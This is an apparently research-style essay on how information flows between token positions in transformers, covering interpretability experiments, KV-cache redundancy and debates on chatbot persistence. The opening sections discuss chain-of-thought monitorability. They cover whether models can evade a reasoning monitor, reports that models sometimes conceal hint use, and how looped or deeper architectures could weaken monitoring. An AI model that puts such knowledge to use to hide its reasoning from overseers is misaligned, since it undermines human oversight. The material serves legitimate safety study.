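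Looped transformers run the same layers several times for each token. If each loop has its own keys and values, the same-layer rule still applies, and two loops of 40 layers are about as deep as one pass through 80. But some versions share the cache between loops, so the first loop at a new token can read what the last loop produced at an earlier token. *recurrent kv cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* points out that this creates a second path from the last loop back to the first, one that bypasses the sampled token. A limit on the number of loops per token then no longer limits the depth over a whole text.

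### Does long reasoning still appear in text?

For standard transformers, the early experiments supported Korbak and colleagues' expectation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite two studies in which models struggled to evade a monitor without doing worse on tasks they could do only with written reasoning, even though the researchers looked for ways to help them. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) likewise describes written reasoning as a necessary part of the computation on hard enough tasks, but warns that changes in training or architecture could end this.

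The 2026 forum post *cot monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* extended an earlier experiment with complex hints in the prompt to more kinds of hints and more model families. Whether a model needed to write out its reasoning depended on both the model and the task. Models also didn't always conceal their use of a hint when they could have. These results agree with the argument from architecture that a model needs to write out its reasoning only when that reasoning exceeds what it can do in a single pass.

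A more serious challenge came in September 2026 with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Sheffield and colleagues report that its chain of thought is substantially harder to monitor than that of OpenAI's earlier models. They say that the cause is unclear, but that a deeper architecture could be a large part of it. Some press reports suggest that Astra is a looped transformer. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that the depth of its computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues note that OpenAI's models just before Astra may have been shallower than GPT-4, in which case Astra could be two or three times as deep as them.

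*How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* presents the more relaxed view that, if depth is what matters, a 32-layer model that loops twice should be no harder to monitor than an ordinary 64-layer model. This is reasonable as long as the loops don't share their keys and values. But OpenAI had not disclosed how Astra's cache works or whether Pachocki's figure applied to one token or to a whole text, so outsiders could not tell whether the sampled token was still the only way for information to get from later layers back to earlier ones.

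## What do trained models actually send from token to token?

The architecture determines which routes information can take between tokens, but what a model sends along them depends on its training. Researchers have to find this out by experiment, and most of the evidence comes from three methods.

### Three ways to trace a message

Activation patching runs a model on two slightly different texts. Researchers take a vector from one run, usually the residual stream at one position and layer, put it in the same place in the other run, and check whether the answer changes. Suppose the model answers "beer" to a question about one story and "tea" to the same question about another. If researchers copy the vector at the last position after layer 60 from the tea story into the beer story and the answer changes to "tea", the information that decides the answer must have reached that position by layer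 60. The result doesn't show how the information got there or which part of the vector contains it, and other positions may also hold copies.

Attention knockout blocks a connection between positions instead of changing a vector. Just before the softmax, it sets the scores between a reading position and certain earlier positions to minus infinity, which makes those attention weights zero. This is done for every head in a range of layers, and the effect is measured by how far the probability of the correct answer falls. A large fall shows that the model depends on the connection, but doesn't show what information passes through it. An earlier position may still be important when the fall is small, because its information may have reached the reading position in a lower layer or through a position in between.

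Knockout also increases the attention weights on the positions that aren't blocked, because the weights must sum to 1. In the earlier example, "a" read from "Fido", "is" and itself with weights of 0.665, 0.090 and 0.245. Blocking "Fido" raises the other two weights to 0.269 and 0.731, and changes the head's result from (0.910, 0.335) to (0.731, 1.000). The second number roughly triples, even though "Fido" never contributed to it. Some of the damage in a knockout experiment may therefore come from giving the other values too much weight.

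The third method, query-key attribution, leaves the model unchanged and explains why a head gave a position a high score. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) starts with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to rewrite each residual stream vector as a sum of a few directions from a very large set. Researchers label these directions, called features, by looking at the texts in which they are active. For example, one feature might be active on first names.

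Suppose the stream at the reading position is a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ and the stream at the earlier position is b₁g₁ + b₂g₂, where the f's and g's are features and the a's and b's are their strengths. The score then splits into four terms, one for each pair of features:

aₘ bₙ (fₘᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K gₙ)

Real vectors contain many more features, plus a constant and an error term for whatever the autoencoder didn't capture. A large term shows that a pair of features raised the score, but the head's output may not have affected the answer, so Kamath and colleagues also strengthened or weakened features and checked whether the answer changed.

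### Recalling a fact

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) used attention knockout to study how models complete sentences like "Beats Music is owned by" with the correct answer, "Apple". The experiments tested GPT-2 (48 layers, 1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (28 layers, 6 billion parameters), each on about 1,200 sentences that it completed correctly.

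Every sentence contains a subject (Beats Music) and a relation (is owned by). Stopping the last position from reading the subject's tokens in the middle to upper layers reduced the probability of the correct answer by up to 60 percent. Blocking the remaining tokens, which express the relation, reduced it by 35 to 45 percent, with the largest effect in lower layers. Information about the relation therefore reaches the last position before information about the subject. The trend was the same whether the subject or the relation came first in the sentence.

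This order makes sense if the relation determines what the last position retrieves. At "by", the model first has to represent that the relation is ownership. It can then form a query that retrieves the owner of Beats Music rather than, say, its founder.

Meanwhile, the model collects facts about the subject at the subject's last token. Geva and colleagues decoded the residual stream there with the logit lens and took the 50 highest-ranking tokens at each layer. They counted how many appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, leaving out common words. For "Iron Man", the top tokens at layer 40 of GPT-2 included "Marvel", "Ultron", "armor" and "Stark". The share of tokens found in those paragraphs rose through the layers to nearly 50 percent. The share was only 4 percent for the average of the subject's token embeddings in GPT-2.

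Most of these associations come from the MLPs in the early layers. Setting the MLP outputs to zero in ten consecutive early layers reduced the share of related tokens at layer 40 by about 88 percent. Doing the same to attention reduced it by less than 30 percent.

The answer usually appears at the last position when an attention step in the upper layers reads from the subject. Geva and colleagues decoded the output of each attention step separately and found that the final answer was the top token in at least one layer for 68 percent of the GPT-2 sentences. That share fell to 30 percent when they blocked attention to the subject and to 32 percent when they blocked attention to the relation. At the subject's position, the answer ranked about 1,000th on average, so the heads don't simply copy the strongest association.

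Some of the selection takes place in the heads' weights. In 30 percent of the cases where attention produced the answer in GPT-2, and 39 percent in GPT-J, some head's output-value matrix by itself linked one of the subject's tokens to the answer. For such a head, the earlier position may only need to send something that identifies Beats Music, which the head's weights can turn into "Apple". The earlier MLP work still matters, since attention produced the answer up to 50 percent less often when the researchers gave it subject vectors from lower layers.

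Beckmann and Butlin's Michael Jordan example is similar, but the "Jordan" position holds a single fact. In the models Geva and colleagues studied, the subject's position holds many associations, and the reading position selects from them. The logit lens gives only a rough idea of these associations, especially in early layers, and Geva and colleagues left out sentences that the models got wrong.

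The division of labor between MLPs that store facts and attention that fetches them does not hold for all transformers. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirmed that early MLPs play a key role in factual recall in GPT-type models, but found that attention contributed more than the MLPs did in models based on Alibaba's Qwen.

In 2025, Anthropic's interpretability researchers also found that when Claude 3.5 Haiku named Michael Jordan's sport, features related to Jordan raised the score for "basketball", but so did a more general pathway from the word "sport" that favored sports of any kind. So the relation, here "sport", can directly favor a whole class of answers as well as guide a query.

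Finding where a model uses a fact also doesn't show where you would have to edit the model to change that fact. Geva and colleagues cite a 2023 result by Hase and colleagues, who could change a fact by editing weights outside the places where localization methods suggested the model stored it.

### Finding the answer through a label

In factual recall, the weights contain the answer, but a model answering a question about a new story has to find the answer in the text, which it processes before it reaches the question. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) studies how models do this when the question is about what a character believes.

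In a typical story, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. Neither sees what the other does. If asked what Carla believes the cup contains, the model should answer "coffee", but for the bottle it should answer "unknown". The experiments mainly used Llama 3 70B. Each used 80 stories, and the model answered the questions about all of them correctly.

The model retrieves "coffee" indirectly, using labels that record the order in which things appear, although the simplest method would be for the last position to read "coffee" directly. Carla is the second character, the cup is the second object and coffee is the second drink. The researchers call these labels ordering IDs.

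| Layers | What patching located in Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|
| 20–34 | The labels "second character" at "Carla" and "second object" at "cup" |
| 33–38 | Copies of both labels at "coffee", together with its own label, "second drink" |
| 34–52 | The label "second drink" at the last position |
| After 56 | The drink itself, "coffee", at the last position |

The last position gets from the question to the answer in two reads. For the first, it has copies of the labels for Carla and the cup, and its query matches the key at "coffee", which contains the same two labels. The value it receives is the label "second drink". For the second read, somewhere between layers 52 and 56, its query contains this label and matches the same label in the key at "coffee". This time, the value is the word "coffee".

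Prakash and colleagues call each of these reads a lookback and describe it using terms from computer memory. The label in the query is a pointer, the matching label in the key is an address, and the value carries the payload. The pointer and the address don't have to be identical, as long as the head's query and key matrices turn them into vectors with a high dot product. In the Dursley example, the repeated word supplied the match. Here nothing in the question matches the word "coffee", so the model first has to put copies of the same labels in both places.

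The strongest evidence for the labels comes from a patch. The researchers wrote a second story in which Carla and her cup come first and the drinks are new, so the correct answer is "tea". They copied the vector at the last position from this story into the original one. Copying after layer 56 changed the answer from "coffee" to "tea" in all 80 cases, as expected if the vector already contained the drink. But copying between layers 34 and 52 changed the answer to "beer", which is wrong for both stories. This makes sense if the copied vector contained only "first drink", because beer is the first drink in the original story.

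In a related experiment on the drinks' own positions, the researchers reversed the order of the two sentences about the drinks in a second version of the story, then exchanged the vectors at matching positions. The word "coffee" in the original story, for example, now had the labels it would have had if it had come first. The model then answered with the other drink, most reliably when the exchange was in layers 33 to 38.

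These results also bear on He and colleagues' finding that small models can do without contextual values in the last third of their layers. In the first lookback, which happens in the middle of the 80-layer model, the value has to carry context, because the word "coffee" alone doesn't show that it is the second drink. In the later read, the value only has to identify the word at its own position. In this task, at least, a context-free value could supply the kind of information the later read needs.

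The model used a further lookback when the text stated that Bob could see Carla's actions. Bob's beliefs should then include Carla's drink, so the correct answer may change from "unknown" to "coffee". To find where the model kept this information, the researchers patched vectors from a story that said Bob could see Carla's actions into one that said he could not. Patching the sentence about what Bob could see worked between layers 10 and 23, while patching the question and answer worked after layer 31. Between layers 24 and 31, patching worked only when done in both places together.

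Prakash and colleagues explain the gap this way: in those layers, one place holds the address and the other holds the pointer, so changing only one creates a mismatch that breaks the connection. Activation patching can therefore mislead, because a patch that does nothing can look like evidence that the information is elsewhere. The value in this lookback probably carries Carla's ordering ID, but stories with only two characters aren't enough to be sure.

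The researchers also reported the mechanism in a larger Llama model with 405 billion parameters and a Qwen model with 14 billion, so it isn't unique to one model. But the stories were very regular. Labels for first and second place are enough to answer questions about two characters and two drinks, and a longer or less orderly text might require a different mechanism.

### Preparing words in advance

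The lookback experiments concern information the model has already read, but a model could also use the key-value stream to pass on a decision about what it will write later. Anthropic's interpretability researchers found an example in rhyming poetry. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a line ending in "grab it", and the model continued with a line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected it to start the line freely and choose a rhyme only at the end.

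They found this with an attribution graph, a method that *Circuit Tracing* describes in detail. They replace the model's MLPs with a more interpretable substitute that imitates them, and trace how the active features influence later features and the output. For the poem, the graph linked the sound of "it" to the candidate rhymes at the line break, and those candidates to "rabbit" at the end of the next line.

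Because the graph describes an imitation of the model, the researchers also changed features in Claude itself. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". They also inserted the feature for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with the inserted word 70 percent of the time. It often restructured the whole line to do so. For example, a line about a peaceful night became one about a meadow's "verdant green".

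When the researchers suppressed the planned rhymes and inserted "green" at different tokens, one at a time, only the change at the line break affected the final word. Later positions therefore seem to get the plan from the line break through attention, directly or in steps. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. In the others, the model may not have planned ahead, or the substitute may have lacked the right features.

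This experiment shows that the model later uses information from the line break, but it doesn't show why training put the information there. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, distinguish two possibilities, which they call pre-caching and breadcrumbs. In pre-caching, the model computes something at one position because it will be useful at later positions, even if it doesn't help predict the next token. With breadcrumbs, the model computes only what helps predict the next token, and the results happen to be useful at later positions.

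Ordinary training allows both, because errors at position 30 can change what the model learns to compute at position 3. Wu and colleagues removed this influence in what they call myopic training. The model could still learn how best to read from earlier positions, but errors at later positions no longer changed what it learned to compute at earlier ones. If a myopic model does much worse than an ordinary one, the ordinary model must benefit from pre-caching.

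They first tried this on an artificial task in which pre-caching should clearly help. A two-layer model received a random number x at each position and occasionally had to output the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten positions. The easy solution is to compute one sine at each position in layer 1 and add them up in layer 2. Otherwise, the model has to compute all ten sines at the position where it outputs the sum.

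When only 1 percent of positions required the sum, there was about a 90 percent chance that no later position would need a given sine. The ordinary model still learned to compute each sine in advance. Its error was 0.096, compared with 1.10 for the myopic model and 1.26 for always answering zero, so the myopic model had learned very little.

With ordinary text, the difference was much smaller. Wu and colleagues trained versions of the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 on passages of 64 tokens.

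| GPT-2 version | Loss (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.28 |
| Myopic training | 3.40 |
| No information from earlier tokens | 5.33 |

Access to earlier tokens improved the ordinary model's loss by 2.05. The myopic model got 1.93 of that improvement, or 94 percent, without preparing anything for later tokens. Wu and colleagues also trained a model that didn't have to prepare for later tokens but could read the ordinary model's vectors from earlier positions. Its loss was 3.26, close to the ordinary model's, so preparing for later tokens hardly worsened the ordinary model's next-token predictions. In a model of this size, most of the benefit that later tokens get from earlier ones comes from breadcrumbs.

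Pre-caching seems to matter more in larger models. Wu and colleagues compared ordinary and myopic training on eight Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The gap between the two grew with size from 70 million parameters upward, and they considered it no longer negligible at 2.8 billion.

This trend is weaker evidence than the GPT-2 result because the Pythia models had already gone through ordinary training. Myopic training therefore had to replace any preparation they had learned, using fairly little text. Larger models may have had more of it to replace. The passages were also short, so the experiment could have missed benefits that appear only over longer distances.

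The amount of planning also depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) measured how much information a model's internal vectors contain about the tokens it will write later. On one artificial task, this information decreased steadily for tokens further ahead, so the model seemed to plan only the next few. On another task, which a model can solve by working backwards from the end, the information remained comparatively high. Writing a rhyming couplet is more like the second task, because the last word constrains the words before it.

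The rhyme in Claude looks like pre-caching, since "rabbit" is of little use for predicting the first word of the next line. But the planned word also influenced the words leading up to it, for example by raising the probability of "like" in preparation for a comparison with a rabbit. The plan may therefore have helped a little with predicting the next token too, and changing features can't separate the two explanations. Separating them would require training a myopic version of a model as capable as Claude and checking whether it still chose its rhymes at the line break.

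### Why did the head look there?

The attribution graph for the poem can show that a feature at one position influenced a later position, but not why a head read from the earlier one. This gap affects most questions about the key-value stream. It arises because the method fixes the attention weights at their recorded values, as Elhage and colleagues did, to keep its calculations linear.

Kamath and colleagues give the example "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The original graph correctly showed a strong connection from the first "Sally" to the answer, but it didn't show how the model selected "Sally" from all the earlier words.

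Their extended method identifies the heads responsible for each connection, then splits those heads' scores into pairs of features. For the heads that brought "Sally" forward, the scores came from two rough searches, one for any name and one for the name of an aunt or uncle. The researchers then removed the "name of aunt or uncle" feature at "Sally" from these heads' keys but not their values. The model predicted common names for aunts instead of repeating "Sally".

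This extends the standard account of induction heads, in which an earlier head records that "Sally" came after "Aunt", and attention from the second "Aunt" matches that record. Kamath and colleagues did find such a record, but the head that wrote it responded to more than position. Its attention score was high mainly because a first name was attending to a title that often comes before names, such as "Aunt" or "Mr." The match can also depend on more than one pair of features. In a text about "Aunt Mary Sue", the second "Mary" attended to "Sue" partly because "Sue" had followed "Mary" before, and partly because both positions had features for an aunt's or uncle's name.

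In a multiple-choice question about the end of World War II, the relevant heads read from the option with the correct year, 1945, because a feature for correct answers was active there. The letter "B" then moved from that option to the last position. Weakening the feature on that option and adding it to another changed the model's answer.

The most surprising result came from yes-or-no questions, such as whether a banana is yellow. One group of heads read strongly from "banana" when the color was plausible, and another group did so when it was not. The first group's output then signaled that the statement was plausible, and the second group's output signaled that something was wrong with it. The researchers had expected the model to recall the color of bananas and then compare it with the color in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this.

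The "banana" token sent forward fairly similar information in both cases, but different heads read it. The model therefore did the check by matching queries with keys, and you could not tell the result from the value alone. When the researchers replaced "yellow" with "red" in these heads' queries, without changing the text, the model's answer changed from "Yes" to "No". The same heads also responded to whether 18 + 5 = 23 was correct.

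This makes it harder to describe the key-value stream as a set of separate messages. Part of the information may lie in which heads read a position and how strongly. A message can also be spread over several heads. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained an interpretable imitation of attention in an 18-layer model, then a second version that restricted each feature to a single head. To match the first version's accuracy, the second usually needed two to four times as many active features, and its features were harder to interpret.

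They found signs of the same thing across layers. One autoencoder trained on the values from layers 4 and 10 together needed about half as many active features as two separate autoencoders needed for similar accuracy. They presented all of this as preliminary, but if it holds up, the value of one head at one layer will often contain only part of what a position sends.

Query-key attribution leaves several parts of attention unexplained:

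- It splits up the score at each position, but the attention weight depends on all the scores together. To find out why a head did not read somewhere else, researchers still have to go through the other positions by hand.
- Kamath and colleagues left the effect of distance for future work. If a text mentioned several aunts, the model should usually continue with the most recent one, and the features in their example don't explain how it would do so.
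- The autoencoder's error terms can hide whole steps. In the World War II example, the researchers could not fully trace how the model recognized 1945 as correct, because the information from the question arrived mostly through those terms.

The results are also harder to test because other heads compensate, as described earlier. To stop the model from repeating "Sally", the researchers had to change the keys for roughly 3 to 10 percent of all heads. When they kept the other heads' attention weights fixed, they needed to change fewer than half as many.

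*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Tassis and colleagues, 2026) approaches the same problem with a method called ACC++, which needs only one run of the model and no substitute model or patching. ACC++ searches for small subspaces of the residual streams at two positions that cause a head to connect those positions. Like the examples from Claude, its circuits explain individual prompts. Neither method yet provides a general list of what a model's heads respond to.

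## Does the key-value stream hold anything that the residual stream does not?

During generation, the software keeps the keys and values of earlier tokens in the KV cache and discards the residual stream vectors they came from. Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* that, even so, the cache contains no information of its own, and that software could produce exactly the same text without it.

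Their argument follows from how a head computes keys and values. The vector x(l − 1, j) enters layer l at position j, and each head computes

k(l, j) = R(j) W_K norm(x(l − 1, j))

v(l, j) = W_V norm(x(l − 1, j))

Here R(j) is the rotation for position j. The weights stay the same while the model runs, and the rotation depends only on the position, so you can compute the key and the value from x(l − 1, j). This calculation may lose some of the information in the vector, but it can't add any.

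Qasim and colleagues also put this in terms of information theory. Once you know the residual stream vectors at every position in one layer, the keys and values add no information about the next token. To continue the text after that token, however, the model has to process a new position through every layer, and each layer needs its own keys and values from the earlier positions. Computing all of those directly requires the residual stream vectors from every layer.

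The researchers tested the argument on six open models with 135 million to 4 billion parameters. They recorded the residual stream and the cache during a run, recomputed the keys and values from the recorded residual vectors, and compared them with the cached ones. They matched exactly in every layer with full attention. The researchers also had each model write 30 tokens twice, always picking the most likely token, once with the cache and once rerunning the whole text for each new token. All six models wrote the same text both times, but took 1.7 to 3.8 times as long without the cache.

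Chodavarapu and Xu (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalence*, seem to have found the opposite. They gave school math questions to three models with about 2 to 7 billion parameters, running the models with 16-bit numbers. The text generated with the cache differed from the text generated without it in all 31,500 pairs of runs. The likely cause is rounding. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. A model adds in a different order with the cache than without it. When Chodavarapu and Xu switched to 32-bit numbers, which are much more precise, no tokens changed.

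It is less clear how often rounding changes the text. Chodavarapu and Xu report an average gap between the two sets of predictions of about 11 in one experiment and about 0.11 in another, by the same measure. A gap of 11 would mean the predictions had almost nothing in common, which is hard to explain by rounding alone. Part of the gap may arise because the two runs continue different texts once one token differs.

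### A swap that could not fail

Qasim and colleagues also ran a patching experiment on SmolLM2, their smallest model. They gave it two questions: "What is the capital of Australia?" and "What language is spoken in France?" At one layer, they replaced all the residual stream vectors for the question about France with those for the question about Australia. The model then answered "Canberra", with exactly the same probabilities as in the original Australia run. They got the same result at each of the model's 30 layers and at all 24 layers of a second model.

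The experiment could not have turned out differently. From the swapped layer upward, the model uses only its own weights and the vectors it receives from below. After the swap, both were the same as in the Australia run, so the rest of the calculation had to be the same too. A model with random weights would also pass this test, although its answer would be nonsense. The experiment confirms that the architecture has no other route from the lower layers to the upper ones, but it gives no evidence about what the model learned to put in the vectors during training.

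The patching experiments on Llama 3 70B described earlier were informative because they replaced vectors at only some positions. The other positions kept their vectors from the original story, so the answer could have come from either story. The result therefore showed where the relevant information was.

### How much memory would it save?

Qasim and colleagues use their result to propose a memory-saving method called KV-Direct. It stores keys and values only for recent tokens. For each older token, it stores a residual stream vector and recomputes the keys and values from that vector when they are needed.

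Their main example is Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers and a hidden dimension of 2,560. Each layer has four key-value heads, each with a head dimension of 256. At 2 bytes per number, the keys and values of one token take up

2 × 34 × 4 × 256 × 2 = 139,264 bytes, or 136 KB

The first 2 is there because each head has a key and a value. One residual stream vector takes up 2,560 × 2 = 5,120 bytes, or 5 KB, so KV-Direct appears to need 27 times less memory per older token.

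But this compares the keys and values of 34 layers with the vector from a single layer, and the vector changes from layer to layer. Storing the vectors from all 34 layers would take 34 × 5 = 170 KB, which is more than the cache takes.

Storing one vector per token is enough only if the software reruns the layers above that vector. To recover the keys and values of every layer, the software needs the bottom vector, which is the token's embedding. It could instead store the token's number in the vocabulary and look up the embedding when needed.

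| Stored for each token in Gemma 3 4B | Memory | Work needed to recover the keys and values |
|---|---|---|
| Keys and values | 136 KB | None |
| One residual stream vector per layer | 170 KB | Rescale each vector, multiply by W_K and W_V, rotate the keys |
| The bottom vector only | 5 KB | Run the layers again over the earlier text |
| The token's number | A few bytes | Look up the embedding, then run the layers again |

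Qasim and colleagues combine the memory use of the third row with the computation of the second. Their memory figures count one vector per token for all layers together. But their estimate of the extra computation includes only the step from a layer's vector to its keys and values, and their pseudocode stores a separate vector for each layer. Their speed test also measures only this step. For 500 tokens, it took roughly 0.2 to 0.3 times as long as reading the same keys and values from memory, but that speed requires storing a vector per token for every layer.

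This difference matters for their main practical result. They report that over a 20-turn conversation with Gemma 3 4B, KV-Direct kept memory use at 42 MB while the ordinary cache grew to 103 MB. If KV-Direct had stored one vector per layer for each older token, it would have used more than 103 MB.

For any model, you can compare the size of the cache with one stored vector per layer using the formula

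cache ÷ vectors = 2 × key-value heads × head dimension ÷ d

The number of layers cancels out of the ratio. In the standard design, the number of heads times the head dimension usually equals d, so the ratio is 2 and storing the residual vectors instead of the keys and values would halve the memory. Many newer models use grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one key and one value. This shrinks the cache but not the residual stream. The ratio is 0.8 for Gemma 3 4B, and of the six models in the study, only Qwen3-0.6B has a ratio above 1.

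In *XQuant*, Tomar, Hooper and colleagues (2025) had already built a system that stores one vector per layer, and they found the same pattern. The system halved memory use in models with standard attention but would have doubled it in Llama 3.1 8B, which has grouped-query attention. For models like this, they store a compressed version of the vectors that takes up as much space as the cache.

Storing the vectors can still help because they tolerate coarser rounding than keys and values do. When Tomar and colleagues reduced the stored data for Llama 2 7B to about an eighth of the cache's normal size, perplexity on a set of Wikipedia articles rose from 5.47 to 5.54. An established method for rounding keys and values raised it to 6.42 at a similar size. The vectors in neighboring layers are very similar, since each layer only adds to the vector it receives, so the team saved more memory by storing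 the differences between them.

Some models have this kind of compression built in. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) describes multi-head latent attention, which caches one compressed vector per token and rebuilds every head's keys and values from it.

### The layers where reconstruction failed

In 29 of Gemma 3 4B's 34 layers, attention reads only from a sliding window of recent tokens. Qasim and colleagues could recompute the values in these layers exactly, but not the keys. When they ran the whole model with recomputed keys and values, its score on HellaSwag, a four-option multiple-choice test, fell from 49.2 to 25.0 percent, the score expected from guessing.

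They explain that a sliding-window layer rotates each key according to its position in the window, while their reconstruction used its position in the whole text. I doubt this, because their main test used a text of 24 tokens, well within Gemma's window of 1,024, so the two positions should have been the same. *WUSH-KV* (2026) also describes caches that store keys after rotating them and don't rotate them again. In such a cache, moving the window would not change the stored keys.

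Gemma also generated the same 30 tokens when the researchers ran it normally without a cache. The model can therefore recompute these keys from the residual stream, and the fault is probably in the separate reconstruction code. One possible cause is that Gemma 3 rotates keys at different speeds in its sliding-window and full-attention layers. The failure is therefore probably not an exception to the redundancy argument, but the 27-fold memory saving comes from a model on which the method doesn't yet work.

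### Stored information and stored computation

The keys and values add no information if you already have the residual stream vectors for every position and layer, as Qasim and colleagues showed. They can add information if you have only some of those vectors.

The keys and values of earlier tokens hold a great deal that the vector at the current position does not. In Gemma 3 4B, that vector has 2,560 numbers, while the keys and values of 1,000 earlier tokens have about 70 million. Qasim and colleagues tested what happens when a model loses access to older tokens by deleting all but the most recent entries in SmolLM2's cache and not recomputing the deleted ones.

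| Tokens kept in SmolLM2's cache | Perplexity (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| All | 26.5 |
| Last 128 | 38.2 |
| Last 64 | 65.3 |
| Last 32 | 135.4 |

Some of this damage may come from deleting the first tokens, which heads often attend to when nothing else is relevant. Even so, the "all you need" in the paper's title is true only of the residual streams at all positions taken together, not of the one at the position where the model makes its prediction.

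If you have the text so far and the model's weights, the keys and values add no information, because you can compute them from those. But storing them in the KV cache saves work, since the model doesn't have to recompute them for each new token.

Qasim and colleagues therefore call the cache "a speed optimisation and nothing more". Apart from rounding, this is a fair description of the cache, but not of the key-value stream, which later positions read whether or not the software uses a cache.

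The key-value stream contains no information beyond the text and the weights, but it affects what a model can work out at a given position. If a position could read only the embeddings of earlier tokens and none of the results computed there, it would have the same information but would have to redo all the useful work of the earlier positions within its own pass through the layers. For a long text, there are too few layers to do this.

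### Is the transcript the only link?

This distinction helps with a dispute about whether a chatbot could be the same individual throughout a conversation. In *AI Consciousness: A Centrist Manifesto* (2025), the philosopher Jonathan Birch calls the impression that we are talking to one lasting individual the "persisting interlocutor illusion". He argues that each step in a conversation is a separate event, and that one step may take place in Vancouver and the next in Virginia. He compares this to seeing a different doctor at every appointment, where each doctor can read the full notes from the last visit but is still a different person.

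Birch thinks that only the transcript and the similarity of the weights connect one step to the next, and that this is too little for anyone to persist. He allows that the model might reconstruct beliefs and desires from the conversation at each step. But he expects these to differ substantially from the earlier ones, because the model's internal state at one step determines little of its state at the next.

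Beckmann and Butlin reply that attention connects positions much more richly than the transcript could, because later positions read internal results directly. Some of those results resemble beliefs, such as that Michael Jordan plays basketball, or intentions, such as the rhyme Claude had planned for the end of its line. They think the best candidate for a mind, at least before considering a model's personas, is the "virtual instance", meaning the model as it runs in one conversation, on whatever hardware.

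Beckmann and Butlin are right about how generation works, but the large number of connections doesn't show that they carry more information than the transcript and weights contain. The connections are richer because they also carry the results of earlier computation.

Birch's claim that the states would differ substantially is also doubtful when the model stays the same. Apart from rounding, the stored keys and values and the next input fully determine the next state. That input is the token the software draws or, between replies, what the user writes.

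*Are LLMs Persisting Interlocutors?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, goes further and argues that randomness does not matter. Suppose you list five things you might do, give each a probability, and choose one by a random draw. If you go for a walk as a result, you are still the same person who wrote the list. The essay also objects to the comparison with doctors, because a doctor's state of mind depends on much more than the notes they read. A closer comparison would be a series of doctors with identical brains and past experiences.

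The case is harder when a conversation moves to a different data center, because the cache may not move with it. According to Beckmann and Butlin, transferring the cache takes a lot of resources, so the usual practice is to send the text and have the new server rebuild the keys and values from it (prefilling). The transcript is then the only record of the conversation that passes between the servers, much as Birch describes. But the new server runs the same model on the same tokens, so it produces almost exactly the same keys and values, including those that represent a planned rhyme. The transcript must therefore contain every token the model processed, even hidden instructions and any reasoning the user never saw.

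Beckmann and Butlin see two ways to interpret this. Each server might host a new virtual instance that begins by repeating its predecessor's history, or there might be one virtual instance throughout, whose internal states the servers rebuild from time to time. The redundancy argument can't settle which is right, because the keys and values are the same on both interpretations. The answer depends on what you think persistence requires. The philosopher Derek Parfit held that what matters is psychological continuity, whatever its cause, so on his view a rebuilt cache could be enough. It isn't enough if you think the same physical process has to continue.

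Some services switch between a standard model and a reasoning model partway through a conversation. The new model can't use the old keys and values, because they work only with the weights that produced them. It has to process the transcript again with its own weights, which produces different keys and values. The transcript therefore determines a model's internal state only when the weights are fixed.

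Beckmann and Butlin expect the new model to recreate some of the old content, such as the topic of the conversation, but lose much of the rest. For example, if the switch came just after Claude had written "His hunger", the new model might finish the line with "habit" instead of "rabbit". They conclude that such a conversation contains a series of minds, if it contains any. The philosopher David Chalmers instead treats the whole sequence as a single "thread" that persists through the change.

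The rhyme example is a thought experiment, but researchers could test how much of a plan survives. They could stop a model partway through a line after it had settled on a rhyme, have a second model finish the line, and count how often the second model chose the same word. They would also need the first model to finish the line from a rebuilt cache, because some lines may leave only one natural rhyme whichever model finishes them.

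## Why is the hidden dimension called the bottleneck, and how much fits through it?

Attention lets later positions access results computed at earlier positions, but neither the values that move sideways between positions nor the vector that moves up through the layers carries a full record of how those results were computed. Janus's post makes this point and concludes that the model's hidden dimension, d, is "the bottleneck in both cases".

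Elhage and colleagues had already compared the dimensions of the residual stream to memory or bandwidth, and expected them to be in high demand. Halfway up a 50-layer transformer, the MLPs below together have 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and so do the MLPs above. Everything the lower neurons send to the upper ones at a given token position has to fit into one vector of d numbers.

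The claim holds for a single position at a single layer. It doesn't hold for the model as a whole.

### What one vector can pass on

In "Fido is a", each head in layer 21 computes its key and value for "a" from the vector that enters the layer at that position. The residual stream carries the same vector upwards, and everything layer 21 adds to it comes from earlier positions or from later steps that use the vector.

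Suppose the model has dropped the dog's name by this point, so that "Fido is a" and "Rex is a" give exactly the same vector at "a". Layer 21 then computes the same keys and values there for both texts, and no later step can recover the name from them. Information theory calls the general rule the data processing inequality. If S is everything that went into the vector x, and Y is anything computed from x alone, then

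I(S; Y) ≤ I(S; x)

where I(S; Y) measures how much Y reveals about S. Further processing can make information easier to use, but it can't add information about S.

The proof covers only what leaves this one position at this one layer, so the model may still get the name from somewhere else. A higher layer at "a" can read from "Fido" again, and later positions can read the keys and values that "a" produced in lower layers, before the name disappeared.

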